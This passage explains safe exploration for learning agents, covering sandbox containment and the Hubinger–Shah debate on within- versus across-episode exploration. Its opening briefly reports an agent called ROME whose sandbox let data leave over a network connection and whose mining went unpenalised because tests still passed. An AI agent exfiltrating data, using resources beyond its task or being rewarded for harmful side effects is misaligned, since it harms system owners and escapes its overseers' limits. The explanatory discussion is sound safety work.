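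In a sandbox, unlike in a simulator, a language model agent runs real programs on real processors. The sandbox limits how far the consequences can spread. A lost file can be restored from a copy, but data that has left through a network connection cannot be recalled, and ROME's sandbox allowed such a connection.

Containing the harm also does not teach the agent to avoid it. A rollout that deletes files in a disposable copy of a system but still passes its tests loses no reward, as with ROME's mining. The agent may later work on a system that is not disposable, so the designer still has to penalize the deletion.

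### The dispute over what safe exploration means

Researchers disagree about which kind of exploration safe exploration research should address. In *Exploring Safe Exploration* (2020), Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two kinds. *Within-episode exploration* helps the agent get more reward in the current episode, as when a robot opens drawers to find a key it needs, so ordinary training rewards it. *Across-episode exploration* gathers data for later training, often reducing reward in the current episode, as when a training algorithm adds random actions. Designers have to add this kind because ordinary training doesn't reward it. Hubinger argues that safe exploration research is about making across-episode exploration less damaging. This matters most for systems that learn while in use, where gathering data about car crashes could mean crashing a car.

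One common definition of safe exploration is that the agent makes no accidental mistakes. Hubinger objected that "accidental" has no clear meaning from the agent's point of view. An agent that never fails by its own standards is capable, but it could still be pursuing the wrong goal.

Rohin Shah, whose comments had prompted the essay, replied that the definition makes sense from an engineer's point of view. An engineer who wants to train a self-driving car without any collisions can use knowledge the car lacks to guide its training. Shah said that Hubinger's definition seemed to describe the same work, and asked for a case that would count as improving across-episode exploration but not as preventing accidents. Hubinger did not offer one because, he said, the idea of an accident was too unclear to build an example on.

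Aray, a commenter who had worked on Safety Gym, doubted that the boundary between episodes would last, since people learn without episodes. Aray also doubted that accidents form a separate class. A robot arm hitting a table is an accident, but movements that wear out its joints are undesirable too. Hubinger agreed that the essay had perhaps drawn the line too sharply, but still distinguished exploration that training rewards from exploration that it doesn't.

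RL2 and E-RL2 support that revision, because training rewards their exploration even though it crosses episode boundaries. A designer can reduce the number of random actions or block the dangerous ones if those cause the harm, but has to change the objective if the agent has learned to explore harmfully because doing so increases its reward. The distinction matters less for measuring harm, since Safety Gym's average cost over all of training includes both kinds.

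Another commenter suggested treating all the episodes as one long decision problem and minimising total regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. If a catastrophe would dominate that total, any algorithm with low regret has to avoid it. This makes safe exploration part of learning well, but it measures harm and reward on a single scale again, so enough reward can make up for harm.
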